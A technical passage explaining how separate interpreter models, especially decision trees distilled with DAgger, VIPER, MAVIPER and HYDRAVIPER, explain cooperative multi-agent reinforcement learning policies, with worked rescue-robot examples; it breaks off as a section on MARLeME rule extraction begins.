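# Explaining multi-agent reinforcement learning with separate interpreter models

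## What an interpreter model is and how one is built

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents, such as robots in a warehouse, vehicles in traffic or players in a video game, into one environment. Their interests may conflict, coincide or partly overlap. When their interests coincide completely, all agents receive the same reward and must learn to work as a team.

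An agent acts by its policy, the rule that turns what it observes into an action. In current systems this rule is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its weights why, for example, a robot turned left. An interpreter is a separate model that researchers train or build to explain the actions of existing agents without changing their policies. It may be a decision tree, a list of rules, a graph, a set of influence scores or a program that writes sentences.

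### A medic and an engineer

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, describe a task small enough to follow by hand. A medic and an engineer search twenty rooms, laid out in a grid of four by five, for victims. Both can move to a neighbouring room in any of four directions. The engineer can also remove rubble, and the medic can treat victims. Some victims lie under rubble, where nobody can find them until the engineer has cleared it. (In the accuracy tests of Zhang and colleagues the two agents followed hand-written rules, which gave the researchers the true reason for every step. A trained team would face the same task without supplying the reasons.)

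At each time step, both agents choose an action, and the pair of choices is called the joint action. With five actions each, there are 25 joint actions. One run of the simulation produces a trajectory, the recorded sequence of states, actions and sometimes rewards.

The standard formal model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it as a tuple of nine parts, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Ωᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩ in slightly altered notation:

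| Symbol | Meaning | For the medic and the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of agents | the two of them |
| S | the true states of the world | both positions, all rubble, all victims (even buried ones), the rooms explored |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | four moves, plus treating or clearing |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a turns state s into s′ | clearing takes the rubble out of the engineer's room |
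| R(s, a) | a single reward for the whole team | for example, points for each rescue |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | what an agent finds as it moves about |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of joint observation o after a has led to s′ | a buried victim does not show |
| H | the number of time steps | the length of the mission |
| γ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much less a late rescue counts than an early one |

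No agent observes the state s itself, so it pays an agent to remember its past observations and actions, its history hᵢ. A local policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action after each history. The joint policy is the product of the local ones:

π(a | h) = ∏ᵢ πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ)

The goal of training is to find the joint policy with the highest expected total discounted reward. Because the joint policy is a product of the agents' individual policies, the medic's choice has no effect on the engineer's choice at the same step once their histories are fixed. Any coordination between them must come from earlier training or from events that affected both histories.

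There are so many possible policies that learning algorithms sample them rather than list them all. By Amato's formula, an agent with five actions and only two possible observations would have 5¹⁵ deterministic policies, about 30 billion, for a four-step mission. A pair of such agents would have the square of that number.

Training and execution can each be centralised or decentralised. A central controller can both train and run the team, which lets each action depend on what every agent has seen, but the number of joint actions and observations grows exponentially with the number of agents. More commonly, the agents train together and act separately. The training algorithm may use the true state and the other agents' policies, but afterwards each agent has only its own history. Agents can also learn separately from the start. Researchers call execution decentralised whenever each agent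 acts on its own partial observation, however it was trained.

Five kinds of simulated environment recur in work on interpreters:

- Particle worlds: simple bodies move about a plane to reach landmarks, chase one another or keep out of the way.
- StarCraft micromanagement: each agent commands one unit in a small battle of the video game and sees only that unit's surroundings.
- Overcooked: in the simplified kitchen of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, serve the soup and share a reward of 20.
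- Search and rescue: robots find victims and deal with rubble or fires, as the medic and the engineer do.
- Robot soccer: in the Takeaway game that Kazhdan, Shams and Liò used in *MARLeME* (2020), three learning "takers" try to win the ball from four hand-coded "keepers".

### Why a single step can involve the whole team

Suppose the engineer is in room (1, 0), in the top row, and moves east. Zhang and colleagues chose this position because two habits lead to the same step. An engineer that clears rubble as soon as it turns up may be heading for a blocked room, while one that explores every room before clearing anything may be heading for an unexplored room. The engineer's next step would show which habit it has.

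The medic's presence adds other possible explanations for why the engineer passed some rubble and left it. The medic may usually be busy at the other end of the grid for several more steps, so that clearing the rubble now would gain nothing. Or the pair may have developed a division of labour during training, with the medic in the west and the engineer in the east. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes an Overcooked kitchen in which the cooks would benefit from dividing the work, with one serving and the other cooking. Tasks also have an order, so a medic standing idle beside a blocked room makes sense only to someone who knows that the engineer has to clear it first.

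Under decentralised execution, as in the product formula, the engineer's action depends only on the engineer's own history, so a complete account of the mechanism need not mention what the medic is doing out of sight. But training shaped that mechanism by rewarding the engineer for going east alongside a medic who behaved in a certain way. Someone who asks why the engineer went east may want to know about the mechanism or about how training produced it.

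Explanation methods have addressed different dependencies among agents and their tasks. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a rescue example in which a flying robot has to cooperate with one of two ground robots, so the algorithm searches for combinations of actions instead of single ones. In *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries* (2023), the user proposes an order of tasks. If the team's policy cannot produce that order, the method explains why, for example because a precondition is unmet or a task needs more than one agent.

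Both assume more centralized knowledge than a team of agents acting separately provides. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025), in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, assume instead that agents have no common clock and that each records only its own tasks. If the medic treats a victim in one corner while the engineer clears rubble in another, their records may not show which happened first. The method's explanations then state that a certain task may need to come earlier, not that it must.

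### Three routes to an explanation

Researchers can train a team of agents whose policies people can read from the outset. They often use a concept bottleneck, a narrow layer of nameable concepts that the network's information has to pass through. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses such cooperation concepts to divide credit for the team's reward, and users can alter a concept after training to look for biases in how the agents cooperate. *Escaping Local Views* (2026) offers a plug-in module for agents that train together and act separately, and aligns the concepts of agents with different partial views. These methods have to be applied during training, so they don't help with a team that already exists. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, also object that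 a built-in structure often lowers performance and misses behaviour that emerges between agents. *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* claims to overcome the trade-off between interpretability and performance, so the size of the performance loss is in dispute.

Poupart and colleagues prefer to inspect the trained network directly, for instance by tracing which inputs mattered to a decision or by changing the network's internal activity and observing how the action changes. This requires access to the network's internals but no second model.

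Building a separate interpreter doesn't require training a new team or, in many designs, access to the agents' internals. Kazhdan and colleagues record the trajectories of a trained team and fit readable models to them. A surrogate is a simpler model trained to choose the same actions as the original policy, and training it on those actions is called distillation. Kazhdan and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work that trained graph neural networks to predict agents' actions and then inferred social influence from the networks' components. They argue that rules have well-understood methods of analysis, which those networks lacked. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) lists 88 works on readable policies, of which 54 learn a readable policy directly and 34 fit a surrogate. Half of the surrogates are decision trees.

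A separate interpreter can match an agent's actions without matching its reasons. Fidelity measures how often the interpreter's predicted action is the agent's real one. Faithfulness is a stronger property, requiring the explanation to give the considerations that actually produced the action. Zhang and colleagues concede that explanations made after training are not guaranteed to be faithful, but reply that they only need to be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict pets and one another with rough mental models. That seems right for a rescuer who wants to know where a robot will go next, but less so for an engineer looking for a fault that has not yet appeared in the agent's behaviour. Kazhdan and colleagues mention the alternative of replacing the original agent with the surrogate. The readable model is then the policy itself, and is judged by how well it plays.

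### The decisions a builder has to make

Building an interpreter model starts with deciding who will use it and what they want to know. Kitware's *MIXTAPE*, a software platform developed with Army funding, is intended for tactical planners, system operators and AI developers. A developer may want to know whether two agents have learned to coordinate. An operator in the field is more likely to ask the kinds of question that Boggess and colleagues answer: when the agents do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do afterwards. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, worry that explanations aimed at one audience are hard to compare, so they add measures that don't depend on the user, such as how much the rules for two agents differ.

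The question also determines the explanation's scope. Saulières separates explanations of a whole policy, of one sequence of events and of one action. For example, "The engineer explores before clearing" summarises a policy, while "the engineer went east because room (2, 0) was unexplored" explains one action. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) notes that one question-answering system's answers look like explanations of particular decisions but describe likely paths, not one particular run. Similarly, an answer about when the engineer generally clears rubble can be correct without explaining what the engineer did at step twelve.

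Interpreter models differ in how much access to the agents they need. Zhang and colleagues assume black-box access, meaning that the interpreter receives only states and actions. Boggess and colleagues also use rewards, which they combine with changes of state to detect when an agent has finished a task. Some methods use the agent's value estimates (its predictions of future reward), and *MIXTAPE* groups agents by the internal activity of their networks. More access is not always better, because an interpreter with the full state could attribute the engineer's step to a buried victim two rooms away that the engineer had no way of knowing about. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by recording only the rubble and victims that the agents have discovered.

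Next, the builder collects trajectories. *Explaining the Behaviour of Reinforcement Learning Agents in a Multi-Agent Cooperative Environment* (2024) uses 1,500 runs for each Overcooked kitchen. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) had 6,400 trajectories from language models playing the negotiation game Diplomacy during training. Collecting many trajectories is not enough, because a competent team rarely visits the situations in which a surrogate makes mistakes. Some methods therefore let the surrogate act and record what the original agent would have done in the situations it reaches.

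The builder must also choose a vocabulary of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about a state such as "the room contains rubble", and a way to combine them. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) compares some of the options. Maps that highlight important inputs are visually appealing but don't show how the policy uses those inputs. Logical rules let users compare a policy with what they know of the domain, but require much work on the features. Shallow decision trees are easier to read than deep networks, but trees trained separately for each agent can lose the team's coordination.

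How much an interpreter model must learn in training depends on how much its builder has already specified. In the robot soccer study, people wrote the candidate rules, such as one saying that the taker closest to the ball holder should tackle, and the algorithm learned only their order of priority. A tree-learning algorithm selects the tests itself from the features it receives. A ready-made language model may need only a prompt and no further training.

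Checking an explanation can mean measuring its fidelity, letting the surrogate play in place of the agent, or giving the explanation to people. Asking people whether they like it is the weakest check, because it measures plausibility, or how convincing the explanation seems. Yan and colleagues had separate language models summarise the Diplomacy games and propose 14 hypotheses about how play changed over training. Three expert developers rated these a mean of 0.90 out of 1 for helpfulness, but only 3 of the 14 significantly helped a language-model judge tell early play from late.

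### What a missing predicate does

Of these decisions, the choice of predicates leaves the least room for error. For example, an engineer might explore every room before clearing any rubble, while the interpreter's predicates cover the positions of the agents, known rubble and known victims, but not whether a room has been explored. At one moment the engineer is in (1, 0), with rubble to the south in (1, 1) and an unexplored room to the east, so it goes east. Later, everything is the same except that all rooms have been explored, and the engineer goes south to clear the rubble.

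In the interpreter's vocabulary the two moments have the same description, so every tree, rule or graph built from that vocabulary has to treat them alike. The true explanation, that the engineer went east because the eastern room was unexplored, cannot be put together from the available words. No amount of extra data changes this. If P(d) is the share of recorded moments with description d, and P(a | d) the share of those in which the agent took action a, then the best fidelity that any interpreter with one predicted action per description can reach on the record is

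F = Σ_d P(d) · max_a P(a | d)

If the engineer in the example goes east half the time and south half the time, the description's fidelity can't exceed 50%. An uneven split is more dangerous. If the engineer went east in 90 of 100 such moments, the rule "when rubble lies to the south, go east" would be right 90% of the time, and a reader would conclude that this engineer avoids rubble.

Predicates about a teammate can matter in the same way in some environments. The Overcooked study built its surrogates with four sets of predicates, each including more about the partner than the last. In most kitchens the surrogates played acceptably without the partner predicates. In one kitchen, where a barrier separates the equipment so that neither cook can serve soup alone, they needed the predicate for the partner's position to get good results. Reward is only indirect evidence about explanations, but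 the statistical check would have misled the builders more. The original agents' recorded play was most probable under the smallest set of predicates, simply because a coarser description leaves less to predict. A builder also can't just include every predicate, because the full set of ten, most with several possible values, already allows 37,324,800 different descriptions, nearly all of which will never appear in the recorded runs.

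An algorithm can sometimes detect that the vocabulary is too small. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) explains why an action failed in terms of concepts that the user supplies. Its procedure is designed for single agents in deterministic tasks, but it carries over to a medic who fails to treat a victim under rubble. The procedure starts with every concept that was false when the treatment failed, such as "the engineer is in this room" and "all rooms are explored". It then samples situations in which treatment succeeded and removes any concept that was false in one of them. If the user had supplied "this room is free of rubble", that concept would stay on the list. Without it, the list ends up empty, and the algorithm signals that the vocabulary is incomplete. But if the engineer happened to be next to the medic in every sampled success, the procedure would give the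 engineer's absence as the cause and miss the gap in the vocabulary.

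## Copying a team's policies into decision trees

Once a builder has chosen a vocabulary, the most common readable model to build with it is a decision tree, which is a series of questions about the current situation. Each answer leads to another question or to an action. A team whose agents act separately needs one tree per agent. Most methods for teams extend single-agent methods.

### From a log of play to a tree

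Distillation starts with a log of the original agent's observations and actions. Suppose the log holds ten records of the engineer, which either moves or clears rubble. Two predicates describe each observation: whether any room is still unexplored, and whether the engineer's own room contains rubble. In six records some room is unexplored, and the engineer moves every time, even in the two where its own room contains rubble. In the other four, every room has been explored. The engineer clears rubble in the three where its room contains some and moves in the one where it contains none.

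The usual fitting algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every question and keeps the one that produces the least mixed groups. A common measure of mixture is the Gini impurity, 1 − Σₐ pₐ², where pₐ is the share of a group's records with action a. It equals the chance that two records drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different actions. Seven moves and three clearings give an impurity of 0.42. Splitting on rubble lowers the average impurity to 0.24, and splitting on unexplored rooms lowers it to 0.15, so the question about unexplored rooms goes at the top of the tree. CART then splits each group the same way, and uses the rubble question only where no room is left to explore. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one action or the tree reaches a depth limit.

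To explain an action, a reader follows the answers from the top of the tree to the action. The path to clearing says that no room is unexplored and that this room contains rubble. (Some later methods pass such a path to a language model, which turns it into prose.)

### Why the copy drifts, and how DAgger corrects it

A tree can predict the logged actions well and still play badly, because the log covers only the situations that the original agent reached. If the tree sends the engineer south where the original would have gone east, the engineer enters a part of the building that the original never visits so early, with a combination of rubble and explored rooms that isn't in the log. The tree still returns an action, since every situation leads to some leaf, but the log has no example of what the original would do there. This makes another mistake more likely, which would take the engineer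 even further from the logged situations.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, show that if a copy errs with probability ε in the situations the original policy encounters, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of 2% and 25 steps, that is up to 12.5 mistakes. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected number would be 0.5.

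Their remedy, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the copy go astray during training and records what the original would have done there:

1. Run the original agent, log its observations and actions, and fit a tree.
2. Run the tree in the simulator and record every situation it reaches.
3. Query the original policy in each of those situations and store its action as the correct answer, whatever the tree did.
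4. Add the new records to all the earlier ones and fit a new tree to the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the tree that does best in validation runs.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as behavioural cloning (fitting a policy to a fixed set of demonstrations) with an added interactive loop. After one round, the data includes both the engineer's stray step south and the original policy's way back.

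After enough rounds, the best copy's expected total reward falls short of the original's by at most roughly uTε. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the copies themselves reached, T is the length of the run, and u is the most reward that one wrong action can lose over the rest of the run. If the original can recover from a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the shortfall grows only in proportion to T. If a single mistake can lose all the later reward, u may grow with T, and the bound is then no better than the one for plain copying.

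To use DAgger, the builder must have the simulator and be able to query the original policies in situations the team would never have entered. Step 3 is therefore impossible for a team known only from recordings.

### VIPER and the cost of a mistake

DAgger treats every disagreement with the original policy as equally bad. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, use the original agent's value estimates to distinguish disagreements that lose reward from harmless ones. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and follows the original policy afterwards, and let V\*(s) be the expected total reward if it follows the original policy from s onwards. A tree π̂ loses V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π̂(s)) in state s. Bastani and colleagues prove that the sum of these losses over the states the tree itself reaches equals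 the original policy's return minus the tree's.

Nobody knows the tree's action before fitting the tree, so their algorithm, VIPER, assumes the worst one and gives each state the weight

w(s) = V\*(s) − minₐ Q\*(s, a)

VIPER runs the DAgger loop, but before each fitting it draws a new training set from the collected records, with probabilities proportional to w(s). Suppose the engineer's log has 100 records of just two states, with two possible actions:

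| | Early in the mission | Last chance to free a victim |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 90 | 10 |
| Original's action | move | clear |
| Q\* of moving | 10 | 0 |
| Q\* of clearing | 9.8 | 10 |
| Weight w(s) | 0.2 | 10 |
| Expected share of the new training set | 15% | 85% |

A tree too small to distinguish the two states must choose the same action in both. If it is fitted to the raw records, it always moves, matches the original policy 90% of the time, and loses 100 points of value over the hundred records. If it is fitted to the weighted records, it always clears, matches the original 10% of the time, and loses 18 points. Bastani and colleagues construct a more extreme task, in which one policy differs from the original in only one of T steps and earns nothing, while another matches it in only one step and earns almost the full reward.

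In larger trees, the weights determine where the tree uses its limited number of questions. To get a perfect score in the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes, while DAgger needed one with 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees still perform worse than the best possible trees of the same size.

VIPER requires more than black-box access, since it needs Q\*. When the training method doesn't estimate Q\*, Bastani and colleagues substitute the logarithm of the probability that the original policy gives each action. The weighting protects return but reduces agreement with the original in low-stakes states, which suits someone who wants to deploy the tree in the agent's place. The weighted tree is worse than the unweighted one for explaining why the engineer moved early in the mission.

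Bastani and colleagues intended to deploy their trees, because an algorithm can check a tree exhaustively. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that scored perfectly in 50 test runs. A solver nevertheless found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof covers only the surrogate tree, not the original network, which did not have that fault but might have had others.

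### Accurate trees that fail as a team

Suppose two agents have to cover two targets, A and B, and each game starts from one of ten equally likely positions. In five of them, the original networks send agent 1 to A and agent 2 to B. In the other five they do the reverse, so the agents always cover both targets. Someone then fits a decision tree to each agent separately. Agent 1's tree picks the wrong target in positions 1 and 2, and agent 2's tree picks the wrong one in positions 3 and 4.

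Each tree is right 80% of the time, so when paired with the other agent's original network, it covers both targets in eight of the ten positions. But when the two trees play together, exactly one of them is wrong in each of positions 1 to 4, so both agents go to the same target there and the pair succeeds in only six positions. If agent 2's tree had instead erred in positions 1 and 2, the agents would have swapped targets there and succeeded in all ten. Each tree would still be 80% accurate, so scoring each agent separately cannot distinguish the good pair from the bad one.

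Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *MAVIPER*, built two algorithms that differ mainly in how they handle this problem. The simpler one, IVIPER, runs VIPER once for each agent. While it collects data for agent i, that agent acts by its current tree and all the others keep their networks. The weight comes from a centralised critic, a value network left over from joint training that takes in every agent's observation and action:

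wᵢ(x) = Vᵢ\*(x) − min over aᵢ of Qᵢ\*(x, aᵢ, a\*₋ᵢ)

Here x stands for all the agents' observations and a\*₋ᵢ for the actions that the other agents' networks choose. The finished tree uses only agent i's own observation. IVIPER thus treats the teammates as part of the environment, which is reasonable if only one agent will run as a tree. If all of them will, each tree is trained with teammates that are more competent than the trees it will run with.

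The weights can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose two defenders stand beside an exposed target, and one of them is enough to protect it. The value is 10 if both stay, 9 if one strays and 0 if both do. IVIPER assumes that the teammate stays, so straying seems to lower the value by only 1. It therefore gives this state little weight when training each tree, and if both trees get it wrong, the target is lost.

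MAVIPER, the second algorithm, runs all the current trees together when it collects data, and it averages the weight over the actions that teammates might take:

wᵢ(x) = E over a₋ᵢ of [Qᵢ\*(x, aᵢ\*, a₋ᵢ) − min over aᵢ of Qᵢ\*(x, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)]

For the exposed target, the loss from straying is 1 if the teammate stays and 9 if the teammate strays. If both are equally likely, the weight rises from 1 to the average loss, 5.

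MAVIPER also grows the trees jointly, adding one level to each agent's tree in turn. Before choosing an agent's next question, it predicts for every record which agents' finished trees will give the right action. Because the trees are still incomplete, it makes each prediction with a temporary tree fitted to the data at the node that the record has reached. It then chooses the question using only the records on which enough agents are likely to be right, which means at least two in a team of three. The reasoning is that one agent's correct action is worth little when its teammates get theirs wrong. When there are opponents, MAVIPER makes these predictions only for agents on the same side.

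### What joint growing gained

Milani and colleagues tested both algorithms in three particle worlds with runs of 25 steps. In physical deception, two defenders know which of two targets is real and must cover both so that an adversary cannot tell which one it is. In cooperative navigation, three agents spread out over three targets without colliding. In the predator-prey world, two slow predators chase two faster prey. The original policies were neural networks trained with MADDPG, a standard method in which agents train together and act separately. The researchers compared their algorithms with two baselines. One fitted trees once to the networks' play. The other, fitted Q-iteration, learned a tree-shaped value function without copying an existing policy. The researchers ran each tree-learning method ten times and limited the trees to a depth of six.

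One at a time, the separately fitted trees did well. An IVIPER defender of depth six, playing beside a network, kept more than three quarters of the team's normal success. As a pair they did not. The defenders' success rates against a neural adversary, with trees of depth four, were:

| Defenders | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original networks | 0.90 |
| MAVIPER | 0.76 |
| IVIPER | 0.32 |
| Trees fitted once to the networks' play | 0.26 |
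| Fitted Q-iteration | 0.00 |

The trees suggest a reason. Most questions in both IVIPER defenders' trees were about the real target, which left the decoy uncovered and gave the adversary a clue about which target was real. In MAVIPER's pairs, the two defenders usually concentrated on different targets. The pairs did worse when Milani and colleagues removed either the joint prediction or the new weighting.

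MAVIPER's predators also did better than IVIPER's, though still much worse than the original networks. Against neural prey, they made 1.37 catches per run, compared with 0.88 for IVIPER's predators and 2.54 for the networks. The prey, which have little need to coordinate, improved less consistently.

MAVIPER's advantage depends heavily on the measure. The defenders' reward in physical deception depends partly on how badly the adversary plays, and Milani and colleagues found no clear difference in reward between MAVIPER, IVIPER and the trees fitted once when the trees had a depth of six. MAVIPER had the highest success rate at every depth.

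### HYDRAVIPER: coordination through the data

Growing trees jointly is slow. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* presents HYDRAVIPER, which goes back to fitting each tree separately but gives all the trees of a team the same weighted records. The weight of a record is

w(o) = Q̄\*(o, a\*) − min over a of Q̄\*(o, a)

where o stands for all the agents' observations, a for a joint action of the team, a\* for the original joint action and Q̄\* for the average of the teammates' value estimates. Opponents keep their original actions. Since the minimum covers every combination of the teammates' actions, the exposed target now has a weight of 10, the full cost of both defenders straying.

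HYDRAVIPER also saves more of its simulator runs for later, better trees. Early trees play badly and reach situations that good trees never will, so their data is less useful. After a first batch of runs by the original networks, the algorithm discards records whose weight is close to zero and runs the current trees only often enough to replace those records.

At the end it has one set of trees from each of 100 rounds and has to find the best. The version of MAVIPER and IVIPER in these experiments spent the same number of test runs on every round. HYDRAVIPER treats the sets as slot machines with unknown payouts. After a few runs of each, it always tests next the set with the highest value of

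μ̂ₘ + √(c · ln B / nₘ)

where μ̂ₘ is the average return of set m so far, nₘ is the number of runs it has had, B is the total budget and c is a constant. Sets with high returns get more runs, and so do sets that have had few. Because a team's trees play together in these runs, the selection can also distinguish the two pairs in the example with targets A and B. IVIPER tests each tree beside the original networks, where both pairs look the same.

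The experiments used two particle worlds and two simulated road corridors, one in Cologne with three traffic lights and one in Ingolstadt with seven. In the corridors, each agent controls one junction. All trees had a depth of four. The small budget gave HYDRAVIPER a fifth of the simulator runs in the particle worlds and a tenth in the traffic simulations.

| | Original networks | IVIPER | MAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER | HYDRAVIPER, small budget |
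|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative navigation, penalty (lower is better) | 122.7 | 160.9 | 144.4 | 144.5 | 144.8 |
| Training time | | 41 min | 5.9 h | 3.4 min | 3 min |
| Physical deception, reward (higher is better) | 8.19 | 6.94 | 7.74 | 7.72 | 7.12 |
| Training time | | 34 min | 3.3 h | 20 min | 6.5 min |
| Cologne, queue length (lower is better) | 18.9 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 16.7 | 18.8 |
| Training time | | 9.4 h | 10.4 h | 3.8 h | 31 min |
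| Ingolstadt, queue length (lower is better) | 23.0 | 21.5 | 24.3 | 19.8 | 21.9 |
| Training time | | 21.1 h | 16.3 h | 3.1 h | 1.8 h |

The saving in time is clear, but the differences in performance are less certain. In physical deception, the margins of error of all three tree methods overlap, and performance is measured by reward, which hides failures to coordinate. MAVIPER's advantage did not carry over to traffic, where it had the longest average queues. Replacing HYDRAVIPER's team weighting with IVIPER's worsened results in cooperative navigation and, less clearly, in Cologne.

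In Ingolstadt, the trees kept queues shorter than the networks they copied did, by more than the margins of error. That is good for a traffic engineer who plans to install the trees, but it is a reason to be cautious about using them to explain the networks, because the trees must be doing something different to perform better.

The trees are short enough to read. One of the Ingolstadt trees first splits on the number of vehicles waiting to turn left from a side street. If there are few, it mostly serves the main road, and if there are many, it serves the side street. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* did not test whether such trees help traffic engineers, which it acknowledges would take a user study.

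Seven agents was the largest team anyone had applied such a method to, as far as the researchers knew. HYDRAVIPER's weight includes a minimum over every joint action, so large teams require a lot of computation. Splitting the seven junctions into two groups that have little influence on each other reduced the largest set of joint actions from 1,944 to 72 and the training time by up to 47%, while queues stayed similar. None of these algorithms guarantees a limit on how much return a team will lose. *RGMDT*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, derives an upper bound on that loss.

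### Giving the path to another agent

If a decision path carries information about a policy, another learner should be able to use it. Guo, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Explainable Action Advising for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a team of teachers, distilled each teacher into a tree with VIPER, and used the trees to advise new agents during training. Each piece of advice consisted of an action and the path that led to it.

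The student combines the paths into a partial copy of the teacher's tree. At each step, if a stored path covers its situation, the student usually follows that path. If no path does, the teacher gives advice, provided that some of the advice budget remains and a rule for when to advise allows it. If the student has neither a stored path nor new advice, it follows its own policy. Over time it relies less on stored advice, which allows it to become better than the teacher.

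Storing the path lets a student reuse advice in states other than the one where it was given. If the student stores "every room explored and rubble here, so clear", it can apply the advice wherever those two conditions hold, regardless of the medic's position or anything else not on the path. If it stored only the exact state and the action, it could apply the advice only when that state recurred.

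Guo and colleagues tested the method on Pacman, on a robot soccer attack with two players, and on search and rescue with a medic and an engineer in four or fourteen rooms. In the fourteen-room building, the advised students reached the teacher's level after about 6,000 training runs. A rival method that learns when to give advice took nearly 12,000, although the researchers had the resources to run it only once. Students given explanations also learned faster than students given only actions, though only slightly in robot soccer.

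Students also used the paths to reject advice. In one experiment, the teachers had trained in a building without rubble, but the students worked in one with rubble. A student in a room with rubble ignored any advice whose path did not mention rubble and followed its own policy instead. These students reached the best possible reward within 10,000 runs, while neither training from scratch nor fine-tuning the teacher's network did so reliably. They did nearly as well when they had the teacher's tree but not its network.

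This is good evidence that the paths contain information the bare actions lack. It does not show that the paths describe how the network chooses its actions, since a student benefits from any rule that generalises well. Guo and colleagues designed the method with human students in mind, but tested it only on programs.

### Size, continuous actions and images

A tree of depth four tests at most four features before each action and contains at most fifteen tests in total. In the predator-prey world, each agent observes 22 or 24 features, so such a tree cannot test all of them. Deeper trees can copy more of a policy, but they are harder to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace the path through one of VIPER's deep trees, but nobody can work through the whole tree in their head to predict what it will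 do. Deeper trees also do not always perform better. With HYDRAVIPER's small budget, trees of depth five did marginally worse than trees of depth four, perhaps for lack of data.

Continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, are difficult to represent in an ordinary decision tree because each leaf holds a single fixed action. They also complicate VIPER's weight, which requires a minimum over all actions. Bastani and colleagues did copy a controller for a simulated running robot into a tree that scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189, but the tree had 9,757 nodes.

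*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) puts a linear formula in each leaf of the tree instead of a fixed action. The tree's questions also combine several features, as in "is 0.6 times the position plus 0.8 times the speed below 1?", because a tree that asks about one feature at a time needs many questions to approximate a diagonal boundary. After merging similar leaves, the method described the policy for driving a car out of a valley in two rules with no loss of performance. Its models were smaller than ordinary trees on eight of nine control tasks. On the ninth, the running robot, the ordinary tree performed much worse. It is unclear whether people find these models easier to read, because a weighted sum of position and speed is hard to put into words and six language models judged readability. *ORCAID* uses the DAgger loop but covers only single agents.

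Images are harder to handle with decision trees, because a test on a single pixel is meaningless. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem in Pong by first extracting the positions and movements of the ball and paddle from the screen. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a neural network to compress the screen into 16 numbers and fitted trees to those. In two Atari games, the trees achieved almost the same return as the original agents, or slightly more, for the agents whose play was varied enough to test. But although the trees' rules are readable, a typical one tests whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81, and nobody knows what feature 13 stands for, so the part of the policy that interprets the screen is as opaque as before.

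*ReShap* also fits its trees only to states that the original policy visits, without DAgger's relabelling. In a moon-landing task, one tree agreed with the original in 78% of states and earned 46% of the original's return. A logistic regression that agreed in only 73% of states earned almost twice the original's return. Like *ORCAID*, *ReShap* deals only with single agents, so neither addresses the problem of several imperfect copies acting together.

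*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to trees for teams, in which a language model writes the tree as program code. One part of the tree predicts what the partner will do next, and another chooses an action that fits the prediction. After the program plays Overcooked with a partner, the language model reads a record of the game and rewrites the branch that seems to have caused trouble. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well. Averaged over kitchens and partners, the trees scored 35.4% higher than the average of the comparison methods.

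The trees of IVIPER, MAVIPER and HYDRAVIPER contain no such prediction. They account for teammates during training, and afterwards each tree maps one agent's current observation to an action. An explicit forecast of the partner's behavior explains an action the way people explain teamwork, for example that the cook fetched a dish because the other cook was about to finish the soup. But the tree that makes this forecast is a new policy, not a copy of a trained team's, so it can explain only its own actions.

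## Extracting ranked rules and logic programs from logged play

MARLeME, an extraction library by Kazhdan and colleagues, takes complete rules that people wrote in advance and ranks them, instead of growing a tree. Some of the rules concern teammates, so an extracted model can explain that one agent covers an opponent because a teammate is busy with the ball.

### Candidate rules

A candidate rule has the form "if this condition holds, this agent should take this action". Two rules conflict if they give one agent different actions, or if they give different agents the same action.

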